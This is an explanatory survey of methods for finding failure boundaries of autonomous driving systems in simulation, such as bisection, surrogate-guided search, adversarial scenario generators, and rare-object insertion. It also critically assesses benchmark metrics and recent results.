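Engineers can locate the boundary along a single parameter by bisection if they know one value that fails and one that passes. They test the value halfway between the two, keep the half in which the outcome changes, and repeat. For the cut-in at a closing speed of 10 metres per second, a gap of 5 metres fails and a gap of 60 metres passes. The midpoint, 32.5 metres, passes, and so does 18.75. The next five runs, at 11.9, 15.3, 17.0, 17.9 and 18.3 metres, end in collisions, so after seven runs the boundary must lie between 18.3 and 18.8 metres. Three more runs would narrow it to about 5 centimetres, while testing the whole range in 5-centimetre steps would take 1,100 runs.

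Bisection works only if the outcome changes once between the two starting points. In AutoFuzz's right-turn example, the ego vehicle hit the pedestrian when the car in front started at 3 metres per second, but not at 2 or 4. An engineer who tried 2 and 4 first would see two passes and have nothing to bisect. When outcomes are random, one lucky pass can also send the search into the wrong half, and bisection never returns to the half it discarded.

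The boundary is a curve with two parameters and a surface with three, so engineers would have to bisect along many lines to locate it. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (Zhou, 2025) described rear-end crashes from a Chinese accident database with just four parameters: the speeds of the two cars, the distance between them and how hard the front car brakes. Even in fairly coarse steps, these gave 60,480 scenarios. Running them all would take 151 days at 3.6 minutes a run, the average in the AV-Fuzzer experiments. Bisecting along the distance, with five runs for every combination of the other three parameters, would still take about 38 days.

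### Letting a surrogate model choose the next run

To reduce the number of simulations, engineers can fit a surrogate model to the results so far and use it to choose the next scenario. A common choice is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that assumes similar scenarios give similar results. For any untried scenario, it gives a mean μ, which is its prediction of f, and a standard deviation σ, which measures how uncertain that prediction is. The standard deviation is small near scenarios already simulated and grows with distance from them.

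Suppose the model predicts that the car will stop with 0.2 metres to spare in one candidate scenario, with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. In a second it predicts 1 metre with a standard deviation of 2, and in a third 10 metres with a standard deviation of 2. Dividing each predicted margin by its standard deviation (|μ|/σ) gives 2, 0.5 and 5. If the prediction errors follow a normal distribution, the chances that the model is wrong about whether the car stops in time are about 2%, 31% and practically zero. The search therefore runs the second scenario, adds the result to its data, refits the model and chooses again.

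This kind of learning, in which the algorithm chooses its own examples, is called active learning. A search guided only by the predicted margin would run the first candidate and keep refining a part of the boundary it had already located. Using only the uncertainty would spread the runs over the whole space, including areas where the car is in no danger.

The quality of the surrogate limits how well the method works, as Zhou points out. A standard Gaussian process models f as changing smoothly. A planner that suddenly switches from braking to overtaking can make f jump, and the surrogate will spread that jump over a wide area until it has been fitted to enough runs on both sides.

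### Boundary search for robot submarines

Much of this approach comes from work on unmanned underwater vehicles. In *Adaptive generation of challenging scenarios for testing and evaluation of autonomous vehicles* (2018), Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues tried to find the places where a vehicle's performance changes abruptly, which they called performance boundaries, using as few simulations as possible and without access to the software's internals.

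Their tool, the Range Adversarial Planning Tool, works in two phases, the first of which is adaptive sampling with a surrogate model. *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems* (Mullins, 2018) demonstrates this with a Gaussian process on a two-dimensional test function. The model's predictions barely differ between areas after 50 samples, but they show the boundary sharply after 550. The version that performed best used a simpler method, which looked for places that were far from any earlier sample and where neighbouring runs had given different results (Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley, 2019, *Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles*).

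In the second phase, the tool groups the runs by outcome and picks pairs of neighbouring scenarios that ended differently. In one mission, the submarine has to reach a waypoint, avoid obstacles and keep enough fuel to get to a recovery point. Moving one obstacle's coordinate from 0.80 to 0.79 turns a collision into a safe but abandoned mission. Since almost nothing else differs between the two runs, engineers can use the pair to find the decision that changed. The pair also shows that a boundary can lie between any two kinds of behaviour that the tester scores differently, not only between crashing and not crashing.

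The 2018 method assumed that a scenario always gives the same result. To test the effect of noise, Mullins and colleagues simulated 40,000 underwater scenarios ten times each, with random currents and drifting position estimates. In the same scenario, the vehicle could succeed completely on one run and enter a forbidden area on another. The researchers then built artificial test functions with blurred boundaries, where the chance of the "wrong" outcome is one half at the boundary and falls with distance. Adaptive sampling beat an evenly spread design when the blur was moderate, but its advantage shrank as the blur grew. At a standard deviation of 0.35, outcomes were uncertain everywhere, so the algorithm also spread its samples evenly.

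### DeepJanus: pairs on either side of the line

Riccio and Tonella (2020) applied the idea of opposite pairs to learned driving models in *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*. Their tool, DeepJanus, evolves pairs of similar inputs, such as two slightly different roads, until the model handles one and fails on the other. They call the set of these pairs the frontier of behaviours.

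DeepJanus gives each pair two scores, one of which measures closeness to the frontier. To compute it, DeepJanus runs the car on both roads and calculates a margin for each, which is half the lane width minus the car's greatest distance from the centre of the lane. The margin is negative if the car leaves the lane. DeepJanus multiplies the two margins and tries to make the product small. Margins of 0.5 and 0.2 metres give 0.1, while 0.5 and −0.1 give −0.05, which means that the pair straddles the frontier. Two failures also give a positive product, so they don't count as straddling it. DeepJanus replaces every product that is not positive with −1, so pushing a pair further once it straddles the frontier doesn't improve its score.

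The other score is the distance from the pair to the nearest pair already saved, minus a weighted distance between its own two roads. It favours pairs of similar roads that are far from the pairs already found. Riccio and Tonella found that without this score, the search settled on a tiny part of the frontier.

The test compared two versions of a lane-keeping network that steers from camera images. One was trained on a single wavy road, the other on that road and 30 other types of road. A road counted as valid if its tightest bend had a radius of at least 47 feet, the American design guideline for 15 miles per hour. Of the failing roads at the poorly trained network's frontier, 56 were valid and 173 were not. For the well-trained network, only one of 142 was valid, and the radius of its tightest bend exceeded the minimum by less than half a foot.

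Both networks have failure regions, but the better one starts to fail only on roads that an engineer would not have built. Comparing where networks start to fail is more informative than counting their failures, since a thorough search will find failures in almost any network. But the comparison requires a definition of valid input. A published guideline defines this for the bends of a road, but no such guideline exists for the behaviour of other drivers.

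### Failures that physics did not force

Whether the car could have avoided the collision at all is one part of the question about valid inputs, and it has a fairly objective answer. A car travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) that can brake at 6 metres per second squared needs 10²/(2 × 6) ≈ 8.3 metres to stop. If the driving system takes half a second to react, the car covers another 5 metres before braking, so it needs 13.3 metres in total.

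| Pedestrian appears at | Result | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 8.3 m | Collision | Braking could not have prevented it |
| 8.3 to 13.3 m | Collision | An instant reaction would have prevented it |
| More than 13.3 m | The car stops in time | The system copes |

The failure boundary of this system is at 13.3 metres, and the physical limit is at 8.3 metres. If a pedestrian appears between those distances, the car hits her even though it was physically possible to stop in time. At 11 metres, for instance, the car has 6 metres left when it starts to brake and hits her at 5.3 metres per second (19 km/h).

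The physical limit of 8.3 metres assumes that the car reacts instantly and can only brake. No real system reacts instantly, so engineers can shrink the 5-metre band but not eliminate it. The car might also be able to steer around the pedestrian, which could make some collisions below 8.3 metres avoidable.

Chen, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *FREA*, use avoidability to restrain an adversary, a simulated car trained to cause trouble for the ego vehicle. They define the largest feasible region as the set of situations from which at least one way of driving stays safe. In symbols, h(s) is positive if another vehicle is within a set distance in situation s and −1 otherwise, and

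V(s) = min over all driving policies of the largest h that occurs from s onwards

Some policy can keep the car at least the set distance from the other vehicle throughout exactly when V(s) ≤ 0. If the other vehicle were a pedestrian and the set distance were zero, the car above would be in the feasible region as long as the pedestrian appeared at least 8.3 metres away.

Nobody can try every policy, so FREA estimates V with a neural network trained on recorded drives by several driving algorithms. It then trains the adversary with reinforcement learning. While the ego vehicle is in the feasible region and will still be there at the next step, the adversary learns to get in its way. Otherwise, the adversary learns to give it room.

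At junctions in one CARLA town, an adversary trained without this restraint hit a rule-based driver in 37.5% of runs. With FREA the rate was 5%, although near misses remained more common than in ordinary traffic. The share of infeasible situations fell much less, from 36% to 31%. This may be partly because coming closer than the set distance counts as infeasible even without a collision. The estimate is also unreliable, as Chen and colleagues report that the region changes with the training settings, which they attribute to too little data. They also report that the adversary tends to break traffic rules.

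Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026) object in *ScenePilot* that FREA's region depends on the controller. This is a fair criticism of FREA's estimate of the region, but not of its definition, which covers every possible policy. If none of the recorded drivers could escape from a situation, the network may wrongly learn that escape is impossible.

ScenePilot therefore calculates the physical limit directly. It starts from the safe-distance formulas of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a model by the driver-assistance company Mobileye, but removes the reaction time and assumes the hardest possible braking. For the pedestrian, this gives the 8.3 metres above. It then adds an allowance for swerving to produce a feasibility score, which is negative when neither braking nor steering would prevent a crash. A small neural network that learns during the search provides a second score, which estimates how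 close the ego vehicle is to a crash.

The adversary is trained to make the crash risk as high as possible while keeping feasibility above a threshold. When a step would push feasibility below the threshold, training gives priority to restoring it over raising the risk. ScenePilot varies the threshold during training so that the scenarios spread over what Ruan and colleagues call the boundary band, where a collision is avoidable but the driving system still crashes. In the example, the band runs from 8.3 to 13.3 metres.

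Across eight types of traffic situation, ScenePilot's scenarios ended in a collision 89.3% of the time, compared with 83.1% for the best rival, a language-model-based generator called ChatScene. ScenePilot also produced fewer moments before the crash when avoiding it was physically impossible. But the three driving policies tested were very simple, and each received only four numbers: the distance to the next waypoint, the speed, the turning rate and whether there was a vehicle in front. TransFuser, which drives from raw sensor data, crashed in only 16% of 100 left-turn scenarios from ScenePilot, though this was still more than the 4% with KING, an older generator.

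Ruan and colleagues retrained one of the simple policies on the scenarios, and its collision rate on routes it had not seen fell from 85% to 7%. Training on ChatScene's scenarios instead lowered the rate to 13%. The policy could hardly have learned so much from the training crashes if most of them had been unavoidable.

### Commitment and competence

ScenePilot and FREA produce scenarios near the limit, but neither measures where the limit is. Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) measure it in *Beyond Infraction Scores* with failure-boundary profiles. They build families of scenarios, partly from the Fail2Drive benchmark, in which only one measured quantity changes. In the family they call the Charger gauntlet, two parked cars leave a corridor that narrows in twelve steps from 3.64 metres to nothing.

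Two curves are estimated for each driving system. Commitment is the probability that the car attempts to drive through a gap, and competence is the probability that it gets through without touching anything. A car that stops in front of a narrow gap and a car that scrapes through both have low competence there, but only the second has high commitment. Where commitment is higher than competence, the car attempts gaps it can't reliably clear.

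Each curve comes from a logistic fit:

P(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(x − x*)))

Here x is the corridor width, x* is the boundary, the width at which the probability is one half, and β sets how steeply the curve rises. If every failing width is narrower than every passing one, the slope cannot be estimated, and the boundary is taken as the midpoint between the widest failing width and the narrowest passing one. Bulat and colleagues estimate the uncertainty of a fitted boundary by randomly resampling the runs within each width and refitting the curve many times. They ran each width three times because CARLA can give different results for identical runs.

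Bulat and colleagues also establish the right decision for each case. The car is 1.84 metres wide and needs 2.30 metres, including an allowance for mirrors and clearance. A corridor counts as passable if its measured width is at least 2.30 metres and as blocked otherwise, which gives eight passable widths and four blocked ones. For a left turn across oncoming traffic, the label depends on the gaps that occurred in the simulation. The car should go if the gap is long enough to cross from a standstill with half a second to spare, and wait if the gap is too short even with a rolling start. They score the cases in between separately.

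To check that a scenario is solvable, many benchmarks have a rule-based "expert" drive it with direct access to the simulator's data. That check would have wrongly labelled one whole family of scenarios impossible. In this family, a vending machine juts into the lane, and the expert hit it in all 36 runs, although measuring the scene showed that there was always room to pass.

The seven driving agents were this expert and six learned models. Five of the seven families were the gauntlet, the vending machine, a corridor between the machine and street barriers, the machine clustered with waste bins, and fourteen different objects in the same position. The other two were versions of the left turn, one varying the speed of the oncoming cars and the other their spacing. Two agents each missed one family.

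In the gauntlet, the expert's commitment and competence boundaries are both 3.14 metres. It attempts only corridors it can pass, but it also refuses many that are wide enough. TFv6, the best of the learned models, has a commitment boundary of 2.82 metres and a competence boundary of 2.84. HiP-AD attempts gaps down to about 2.19 metres but passes cleanly only from 2.51. BridgeDrive and SimLingo attempt every width, including the fully closed corridor, but pass cleanly only from 2.90 and 3.38 metres respectively. BridgeDrive pushed a parked car as far as 55 metres.

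### When the driving score rewards a collision

CARLA benchmarks usually rank systems by a driving score, which is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a penalty for collisions and other infractions. A car that correctly stops at a blockage after 40% of its route, with no infractions, scores 40. If another car forces its way through and finishes the route, the collision penalty of 0.6 reduces its score from 100 to 60.

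Something similar happened in the gauntlet. In one run with the corridor fully closed, TFv6 stopped and scored 39.1, while BridgeDrive continued past the blockage and scored 54.5. Across the four blocked widths, SimLingo never stopped and had the highest average driving score of the seven agents, 52.2. The three agents that always stopped averaged between 37.8 and 40.6. Continuing past a blockage did not always lead to a higher score, as BridgeDrive had the lowest average on the blocked widths, 36.1.

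Bulat and colleagues therefore propose a second measure, decision accuracy:

decision accuracy = ½ × (share of clean passes where the way is passable + share of stops where it is blocked)

A car that never moves scores 0.50, as does a car that always goes, provided it passes cleanly wherever it can. The measure covers only the gauntlet and the two left-turn families, because in the other four families the right decision is always to go.

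| Agent | Decision accuracy | Driving score, same three families | Stops at blocked widths (of 12 runs) | Driving score at blocked widths | Waits for oncoming traffic (of 29) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.74 | 79.8 | 12 | 37.8 | 13 |
| TFv6 | 0.60 | 75.5 | 12 | 39.1 | 6 |
| PlanT 2.0, first version | 0.56 | 72.6 | 3 | 44.0 | 0 |
| TF++ | 0.49 | 59.5 | 12 | 40.6 | 0 |
| HiP-AD | 0.44 | 70.4 | 11 | 39.2 | 0 |
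| SimLingo | 0.28 | 63.0 | 0 | 52.2 | 0 |
| BridgeDrive | 0.26 | 71.8 | 0 | 36.1 | 3 |

The two measures agree on the top three agents but differ below that. BridgeDrive has the fourth-best driving score but the worst decision accuracy. Four of the six learned models score below the 0.50 that a stationary car would get, although for TF++ the difference is well within the margin of error.

The most worrying results are in the last column of the table. TF++ stopped at every blocked corridor but never waited when oncoming traffic left too little room to turn. Even the expert waited in fewer than half of those cases. TF++'s ability to recognise a physical obstacle evidently does not carry over to judging a gap in time.

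The exact ranking is less certain. The 95% intervals for the expert (0.67 to 0.81) and TFv6 (0.53 to 0.68) overlap slightly. The labels also depend on choices about which corridor widths count as passable and how much time a left turn needs. The rules class the 2.07-metre corridor as blocked, but PlanT 2.0 drove through it without contact in all three runs. Bulat and colleagues recalculated the scores with this width as passable, and separately with other time margins for the left turns. The expert and TFv6 stayed at the top, SimLingo and BridgeDrive stayed at the bottom, and the agents in between changed places.

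Decision accuracy also counts all mistakes on a passable corridor equally, so a car that stops unnecessarily loses as much as one that scrapes a parked car. This is acceptable for ranking research models, but a developer deciding on a release would want to weigh the two mistakes differently.

### What a measured boundary leaves out

A boundary at one half marks the width at which a car passes cleanly in half its runs, so a safe limit must be wider. TFv6's boundary is 2.84 metres. If its rate of clean passes rose from 25% to 75% over the 20 centimetres centred on that width, it would reach 99% only at about 3.26 metres on a logistic curve. Three runs per width are too few to confirm such a figure. Even if all three are clean, the true failure rate could be as high as 63% at 95% confidence.

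A profile also describes only one axis. SimLingo needed the widest corridor of any agent between the parked cars, 3.38 metres, but got through the narrowest between the vending machine and the barriers, 2.44 metres, so width alone doesn't determine whether it passes. The objects themselves may matter too, though there were too few runs to give more than a hint of this. TFv6 did not pass a vending machine and a plastic chair in two of three runs each, but passed twelve other objects in the same position every time.

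The logistic curve assumes a single crossing from failure to success, but some results don't fit that assumption. TFv6 often did not pass the machine and waste bins when they barely reached the lane, and passed cleanly in every run only when they intruded furthest. In the left turns, several models collided at generous gaps as well as tight ones. When the speed of the oncoming cars varied, the fitted boundary for BridgeDrive was 6.61 seconds, with an interval from 4.18 to 8.19, which is too wide to locate the boundary. Such a model may have several separate failure regions, and a search that follows the edge of one can miss the others. DeepJanus reduces this risk by regularly introducing new pairs from starting roads that have not yet led to the frontier, but no finite number of runs can rule out another region.

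More runs would help with all of these problems, but testing the seven agents already took about 220 hours on one graphics processor. Adding a second axis with twelve values to every family would raise that to about 2,600 hours, or 110 days.

By then the developer would probably have a new version of the software, and the boundaries would have moved. Of the three trained versions of PlanT 2.0, one stopped in 3 of its 12 runs at blocked corridors and the other two in none. Bulat and colleagues saw a larger shift in a warehouse robot tested in Nvidia's robotics simulator, Isaac Sim. In front of stacked cartons, the original robot stopped in all 15 runs where the gap was too narrow, but drove through cleanly in only 11 of the 35 runs where the gap was wide enough. After further training of the whole network, it drove through cleanly in all 35, but in the 15 runs with too narrow a gap it hit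 something every time instead of stopping. Its decision accuracy across three warehouse families still rose from 0.34 to 0.50, so a developer who looked only at the average would have seen an improvement.

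## How are rare objects generated, and do driving models fail on them?

Fuzzing and boundary search vary the gaps, speeds and positions of objects already in a simulator. Neither can create a new object, such as a truck so overloaded with trees that it no longer looks like a truck. To test a driving model on such an object, developers have to find one on the road or make one.

Researchers first tried collecting real images of rare objects. The Lost and Found dataset (2016) covers small hazards lying on the road, and CODA (2022) gathers real corner cases for testing object detectors. These datasets test only whether the software detects an object, not how the car would respond. A tester also cannot move an object closer or remove it. Generated objects allow such changes, but they may look wrong in ways that affect the test.

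### Building the object in 3D

In a game engine, a rare object is a 3D asset, a digital model of its shape and surface. The tester chooses its position, size and movement, as well as the weather and light. Every test also needs a label recording what the object is and where it is, and this label is exact because the engine placed the object. *3CSim* (Čávojský, Šlapak and colleagues, 2024) builds rare scenarios in CARLA this way, and the Fail2Drive benchmark adds animals and unfamiliar obstacles to CARLA routes.

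But Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) point out in *ReactBench-AD* that a model trained on real camera footage may fail in CARLA because the whole street looks different from that footage. They therefore render 3D assets into real recordings and change only the pixels of the object and its shadow. The label stays exact, but the object's lighting or edges may not match the scene.

Inserting objects into a scene also requires 3D models of them. NVIDIA's *Asset Harvester* (2026) builds complete 3D objects from the few angles a passing car recorded. *R3D2* (2025) inserts objects taken from other recordings or generated from a text description. Its realism scores for about 400 objects generated from text were similar to those for objects put back into their own scenes. But these scores compare the statistics of whole sets of images, so a single object floating above the road would hardly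 change them.

### Painting the object into camera and lidar data

Many self-driving cars also carry lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances. If a generated object appears in the camera image but not in the lidar data, the driving system receives contradictory evidence. *MObI* (Buburuzan, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by generating the camera image and lidar data together.

MObI uses a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image by removing a little of the noise at each step. It uses the model for inpainting, which generates one part of an image and keeps the rest. The tester supplies a photo of the object and a 3D box that sets its position, size and orientation. MObI projects the box into the camera image and the lidar scan, blanks out both areas and fills them in over 50 steps. The camera and lidar parts of the network exchange information during these steps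 so that they produce the same object. In training, the network received a photo of a car or pedestrian from one moment in a recorded drive and had to restore the same object in a scene from another moment.

The box also serves as the label, which is correct only if the painted object fills it. To check this, Buburuzan and colleagues replaced 372 real objects with MObI's versions of them and ran an ordinary detector on the results. The average position error for cars rose from 15 to 30 centimetres, and the orientation error from about 1 to 9 degrees. For pedestrians, the orientation error rose from 26 to 43 degrees. The labels are accurate enough to test whether a model stops for a car in its lane, but not to locate a failure boundary to within a few centimetres.

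MObI has more trouble with unfamiliar objects, which are the ones testers most need it to generate. It was trained only on cars and pedestrians, and when Buburuzan and colleagues gave it a photo of a horse, it generated a brown car. If the object were still labelled "horse", a detector that correctly reported a car would be marked wrong. Inpainting can also fail when an object doesn't suit its location, such as a truck on the pavement, and it sometimes alters other objects behind the box.

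### Steering the generator towards a miss

*AUTHENTICATION* (Zarei, Jutras and colleagues, 2025) keeps the object and replaces its surroundings. It cuts a car out of a photo and uses a diffusion model to generate a new background, such as fog or snow, from a text prompt. The car's pixels and position stay the same, so its label remains valid. The new background has no labels, so if the detector reports an aeroplane there, someone has to check whether the diffusion model generated one.

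The search for failures takes place inside the diffusion process. At each step, the method calculates how a small change to the noise ε would affect the detector's loss L, a number that rises as its detections get worse. It then moves the noise in the direction that raises the loss:

new ε = ε + α × ∂L/∂ε

Here α is the step size. Unlike DriveFuzz, this method needs access to the internals of the network it tests, because it calculates the gradient.

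The detector failed on about 6.6% of the generated images by missing the car, misclassifying it or reporting objects that weren't there. It often missed cars in fog and rain, and it sometimes classified a car as a truck when a strip of road was visible behind the car's roof. Zarei and colleagues give no failure rate for the same generator without the guidance, so it is unclear how much the guidance contributed.

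Some images had uneven road markings or unnatural text. Zarei and colleagues found that the images the detector failed on were about as similar to the original photo as the others, and conclude that the failures don't come from especially unrealistic images. However, both groups came from the same generator and could share the same flaws. The failures also persisted when the researchers changed the car's colour or the season to winter. This is better evidence, because it suggests that the failures don't depend on a few particular pixels. The method works only on camera images so far, and it tests a detector, so it doesn't show what a car would do.

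### ExceptionDrive

*ExceptionDrive* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests the planned path instead. It uses counterfactual edits, which change only one element of a recorded scene. The recordings come from nuScenes, a public collection of 20-second drives filmed with six cameras.

Pairing 21 hazard tasks, such as a hidden pedestrian stepping out or a collapsed road surface blocking the lane, with 850 scenes gave 17,850 combinations. Most made no sense. For example, a task about traffic lights needs a junction with traffic lights. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, kept 3,446 suitable combinations. An image editor then inserted the hazards, and a second round of automated review approved 3,181 of the edited scenes. About a quarter of these involve something emerging suddenly, another quarter involve a tight gap or an obstacle to drive around, a fifth involve a blocked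 lane, and only 4% concern signals and traffic rules.

The human driver's recorded path is no longer a valid answer, because it may run straight through the new hazard. Luo and colleagues instead mark a four-sided hazard region on the ground for each scene. For a physical hazard, this is the area it occupies or makes undrivable. For a red light or a right-of-way conflict, it is the area the car must keep out of. They then trace the area that the car's body would sweep along the planned path and calculate two main measures:

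- The Unsafe Rate is the share of scenes in which the swept area overlaps the hazard region.
- Hazard Clearance Compliance is the average of a score that is 0 if they overlap and otherwise min(d/d_safe, 1), where d is the shortest distance between them and d_safe is the required clearance.

Suppose the required clearance is 1 metre and a model plans three paths. One crosses the hazard region, one passes 0.4 metres from it, and one passes 3 metres from it. The Unsafe Rate is 33%, and the compliance score is (0 + 0.4 + 1)/3 ≈ 47%.

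Compliance is at most 100% minus the Unsafe Rate. The fourth column below is Compliance divided by that maximum, which gives the average clearance score of the paths that stayed out of the region. The last column is the average distance between the paths planned with and without the hazard.

| Driving model | Unsafe Rate | Clearance compliance | Clearance score when outside the region | Path shift (m) |
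|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-P3 | 78.1% | 21.0% | 96% | 1.57 |
| Impromptu VLA | 78.9% | 19.6% | 93% | 2.20 |
| LightEMMA | 79.5% | 18.7% | 91% | 1.68 |
| VAD | 80.3% | 13.9% | 70% | 1.68 |
| AutoVLA | 81.9% | 10.4% | 57% | 1.97 |
| OmniDrive | 83.4% | 9.5% | 57% | 1.40 |
| DrivoR | 92.1% | 4.9% | 62% | 1.25 |

All seven models planned to enter the hazard region in at least 78% of the scenes. The experiment does not establish that driving models fail on rare hazards four times out of five.

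The most important missing number is how often the path planned without the hazard already crossed the region. If it did so in 95% of scenes, an Unsafe Rate of 80% means that the model avoided at least some of the hazards, but if it did so in 80%, the edits may have made no difference to safety. Luo and colleagues had these paths, because they used them to calculate the shift, but the main text gives no Unsafe Rate for them. The fourth column shows that when ST-P3 stayed out of the region, it nearly always kept the full clearance. A model that swerved at the last moment would often pass close by, so some of these paths probably didn't lead near the hazard even before it was added, although an early stop would produce the same result.

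The test is also open-loop, and Luo and colleagues state that it does not measure closed-loop safety. A real car would plan again a fraction of a second later and might still stop.

Editing flaws are a less likely explanation for the high rates. Luo and colleagues inspected 168 approved edits by hand and accepted 163. Given the sample size, up to about 7% of approved edits could be bad, which is far too few to explain an Unsafe Rate of 78%. But a network can respond to traces of editing that a person would not notice. Researchers usually check for this with a harmless edit, such as placing the same object beside the road, but Luo and colleagues report no such control in the main text. The models' paths shifted by 1.25 to 2.20 metres on average, so the edits had some effect, but it is unknown how much of that shift was a response to the hazard.

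*Driving on Memory* (2026) offers another possible explanation. It describes earlier work in which a simple network with no camera input scored competitively on nuScenes' open-loop planning test, using only the car's own motion and the navigation command. A camera-based model can learn the same shortcut and mostly extend the car's current motion. ExceptionDrive leaves the motion history and the navigation command unchanged, so such a model would drive through any hazard. This would be a serious defect, but it would have little to do with the hazard being rare.

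### Tests that include a baseline

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) has the kind of control that ExceptionDrive lacks. It erases pedestrians from 246 real scenes, measures how far the planned path moves, and compares this with the effect of an irrelevant change, making the scene look like night. Of 787 combinations of scene, speed and driving model in which the car needed to avoid the pedestrian, only 15 (1.9%) showed genuine avoidance. SimLingo's path moved towards the pedestrian more often than away.

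ReactBench-AD provides the missing baseline. Theodoridis and colleagues insert a standing pedestrian, a crossing pedestrian or a stationary car where the recorded car drives 0.5 to 2 seconds later. They render the object into every camera view and past frame that the model receives. An ordinary detector finds the object in 99.3% of the front-camera images, so it is not hard to see.

They then check two paths against the same object, one planned with the object visible and one without it. A path counts as safe if it causes no collision and stays on the drivable surface. The difference between the two safety rates measures how much the model's reaction helped. The table gives this gain in percentage points, for objects 2 seconds ahead in 3,228 scenes from the NAVSIM dataset.

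| Driving model | Crossing pedestrian | Standing pedestrian | Stationary car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 8.7 | 17.6 | 28.8 |
| Alpamayo 2 | 8.4 | 12.3 | 22.4 |
| DriveWAM | 0.1 | 2.1 | 5.6 |
| AutoVLA | 0.9 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| SimWAM | 0.2 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| ReCogDrive | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.9 |

Four of the six models hardly benefited from seeing the object, even though the cars had room to stop. The cars were travelling at no more than 40 km/h (11.1 metres per second), so they were up to 22 metres away 2 seconds before reaching the object. A car braking from 40 km/h at 8 metres per second squared stops within 7.7 metres.

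The baseline, or how often paths planned without the pedestrian would have been unsafe, matters most for the better models. On recordings that more closely resembled its training data, Alpamayo 1.5 still planned an unsafe path in 62% of scenes with a standing pedestrian 2 seconds ahead, which looks only slightly better than the ExceptionDrive results. The baseline was 97.7%, so the model often reacted to the pedestrian, reducing the unsafe rate by 35.7 points.

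AutoVLA's path shifted by almost 2 metres on average in ExceptionDrive, but in ReactBench-AD a crossing pedestrian shifted it by less than 5 centimetres in 35% of cases. This is weak evidence that part of the shift in ExceptionDrive came from something other than the hazard, because the scenes and hazards differ and the average could be large even if many paths barely moved.

In most failures, the model had seen the object. The Alpamayo models write a short piece of reasoning before they plan. For the vast majority of inserted pedestrians, the models wrote that a pedestrian was there and that the car should slow or stop, but the braking in the planned path was usually too weak. By contrast, Alpamayo 1.5 described stationary cars as stationary only a third of the time.

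More training on ordinary driving can make the problem worse. Over three stages of training, ReCogDrive's score on the standard NAVSIM test rose from 84.1 to 90.8, but at speeds below 20 km/h, its gain from seeing a stationary car fell from 10.4 to 3.3 points. The stages also differ in other ways, so the additional training may not be the only cause. A developer who looked only at the standard score would have missed the decline.

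### When the generator also supplies the training data

Developers can also use the rare objects they generate for testing to train a model. In *M4World*, Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) tried this with trucks hauling large trees. From behind, the branches hide almost the whole truck, and hundreds of thousands of hours of driving had yielded fewer than five clips of such trucks.

Their generator is a world model that produces camera video and lidar scans together. They briefly fine-tuned it to generate the tree-hauling truck, drawing half of the examples from the rare clips and half from ordinary driving so that it could still generate other scenes. It then produced 500 ten-second clips. A detector trained on 50,000 real clips found 1.0% of the tree-hauling trucks in the test set. Adding the synthetic clips to the training data raised this to 69.7%, while accuracy on ordinary objects stayed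 the same.

This is a large improvement, but the test set contained only 99 labelled boxes, and the detector went from finding one to finding 69. Because the cameras record ten frames a second, a single truck in view for ten seconds could supply that many boxes. Cheng and colleagues do not say where the boxes came from. If they came from the few real clips, the generator may have trained on the same trucks, and if they came from the generator, the detector may have learned to recognise its style. Either way, the result would not show that the detector can find a new tree-hauling truck on a real road.

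Longer training can also make synthetic data look more useful than it is. In *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks*, Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2025) noticed that earlier studies trained detectors on synthetic data and then on real data, for twice as long as the detectors used for comparison. When Zeng and colleagues doubled the training time on real data alone, the detector scored 38.4 on a standard accuracy measure, compared with 38.1 using data from the best of five earlier generators. Adding 420 samples from their own method, which inserts 3D assets into real video, raised the score only from 38.4 to 38.7 after the longer training, but from 34.5 to 36.1 after the shorter training.

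Synthetic data seem to help more when they target a class with few examples. In *LTDA-Drive*, Yurt, Ye and colleagues (2025) replaced some of the cars in KITTI, an older driving dataset, with generated cyclists, which raised the number of cyclists from 734 to 1,509. At medium difficulty, 3D detection accuracy rose from 9.0 to 12.2 for cyclists and fell from 43.7 to 43.2 for cars.

A driving model trained on a generator's output needs a test set from another source. Every inserted object may carry the same faint marks, such as a slightly wrong shadow, and a model can learn to brake for the marks. It could then score higher on a test made with the same generator. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports a related effect, where each driving model improved most on scenes generated specifically to make it fail. In *Gen-NCAP*, Li, Wang and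 colleagues (2026) offer one generator for both training data and a benchmark of 300 scenarios. A developer can safely use it for either purpose, but using it for both risks this problem.

To keep ReCogDrive from learning to brake at every sign of editing, Theodoridis and colleagues trained it on 11,742 scenes with an object in the car's path, the same number with the object harmlessly to the side, and the same number of unedited scenes. Braking was therefore the wrong response in half the edited scenes. For the dangerous scenes, they calculated a path that stops 1 metre short of the object, with braking capped at 8 metres per second squared. If the car is travelling at 10 metres per second towards an object 13.5 metres away, it has 12.5 metres to stop in, so the model learns to brake at 10²/(2 × 12.5) = 4 metres per second squared.

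After the training, the gain from seeing the object on ReactBench-AD rose from 0.5 to 41.4 points, averaged over all objects and distances. The model's score on ordinary driving barely changed, from 86.2 to 86.0. Theodoridis and colleagues then ran two tests on material the model had not trained on. In the first, which used inserted animals, the gain rose from 0.1 to 28.1 points. The second used 308 real images with a nearly stationary vehicle 5 to 15 metres ahead. The researchers changed only the speed reported to the model, so that the car appeared to be heading for a collision. The share of safe plans rose from 6.8% before the training to 54.2% after it. Editing marks cannot explain this rise, because the images were unedited.

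These tests are still open-loop. In *CriticalScenes*, Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026) trained two driving models on generated near-collisions and found that both planned better in critical scenes. In closed-loop tests, the benefit differed between the two models.

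## How are ambiguous cues generated, and what do they reveal?

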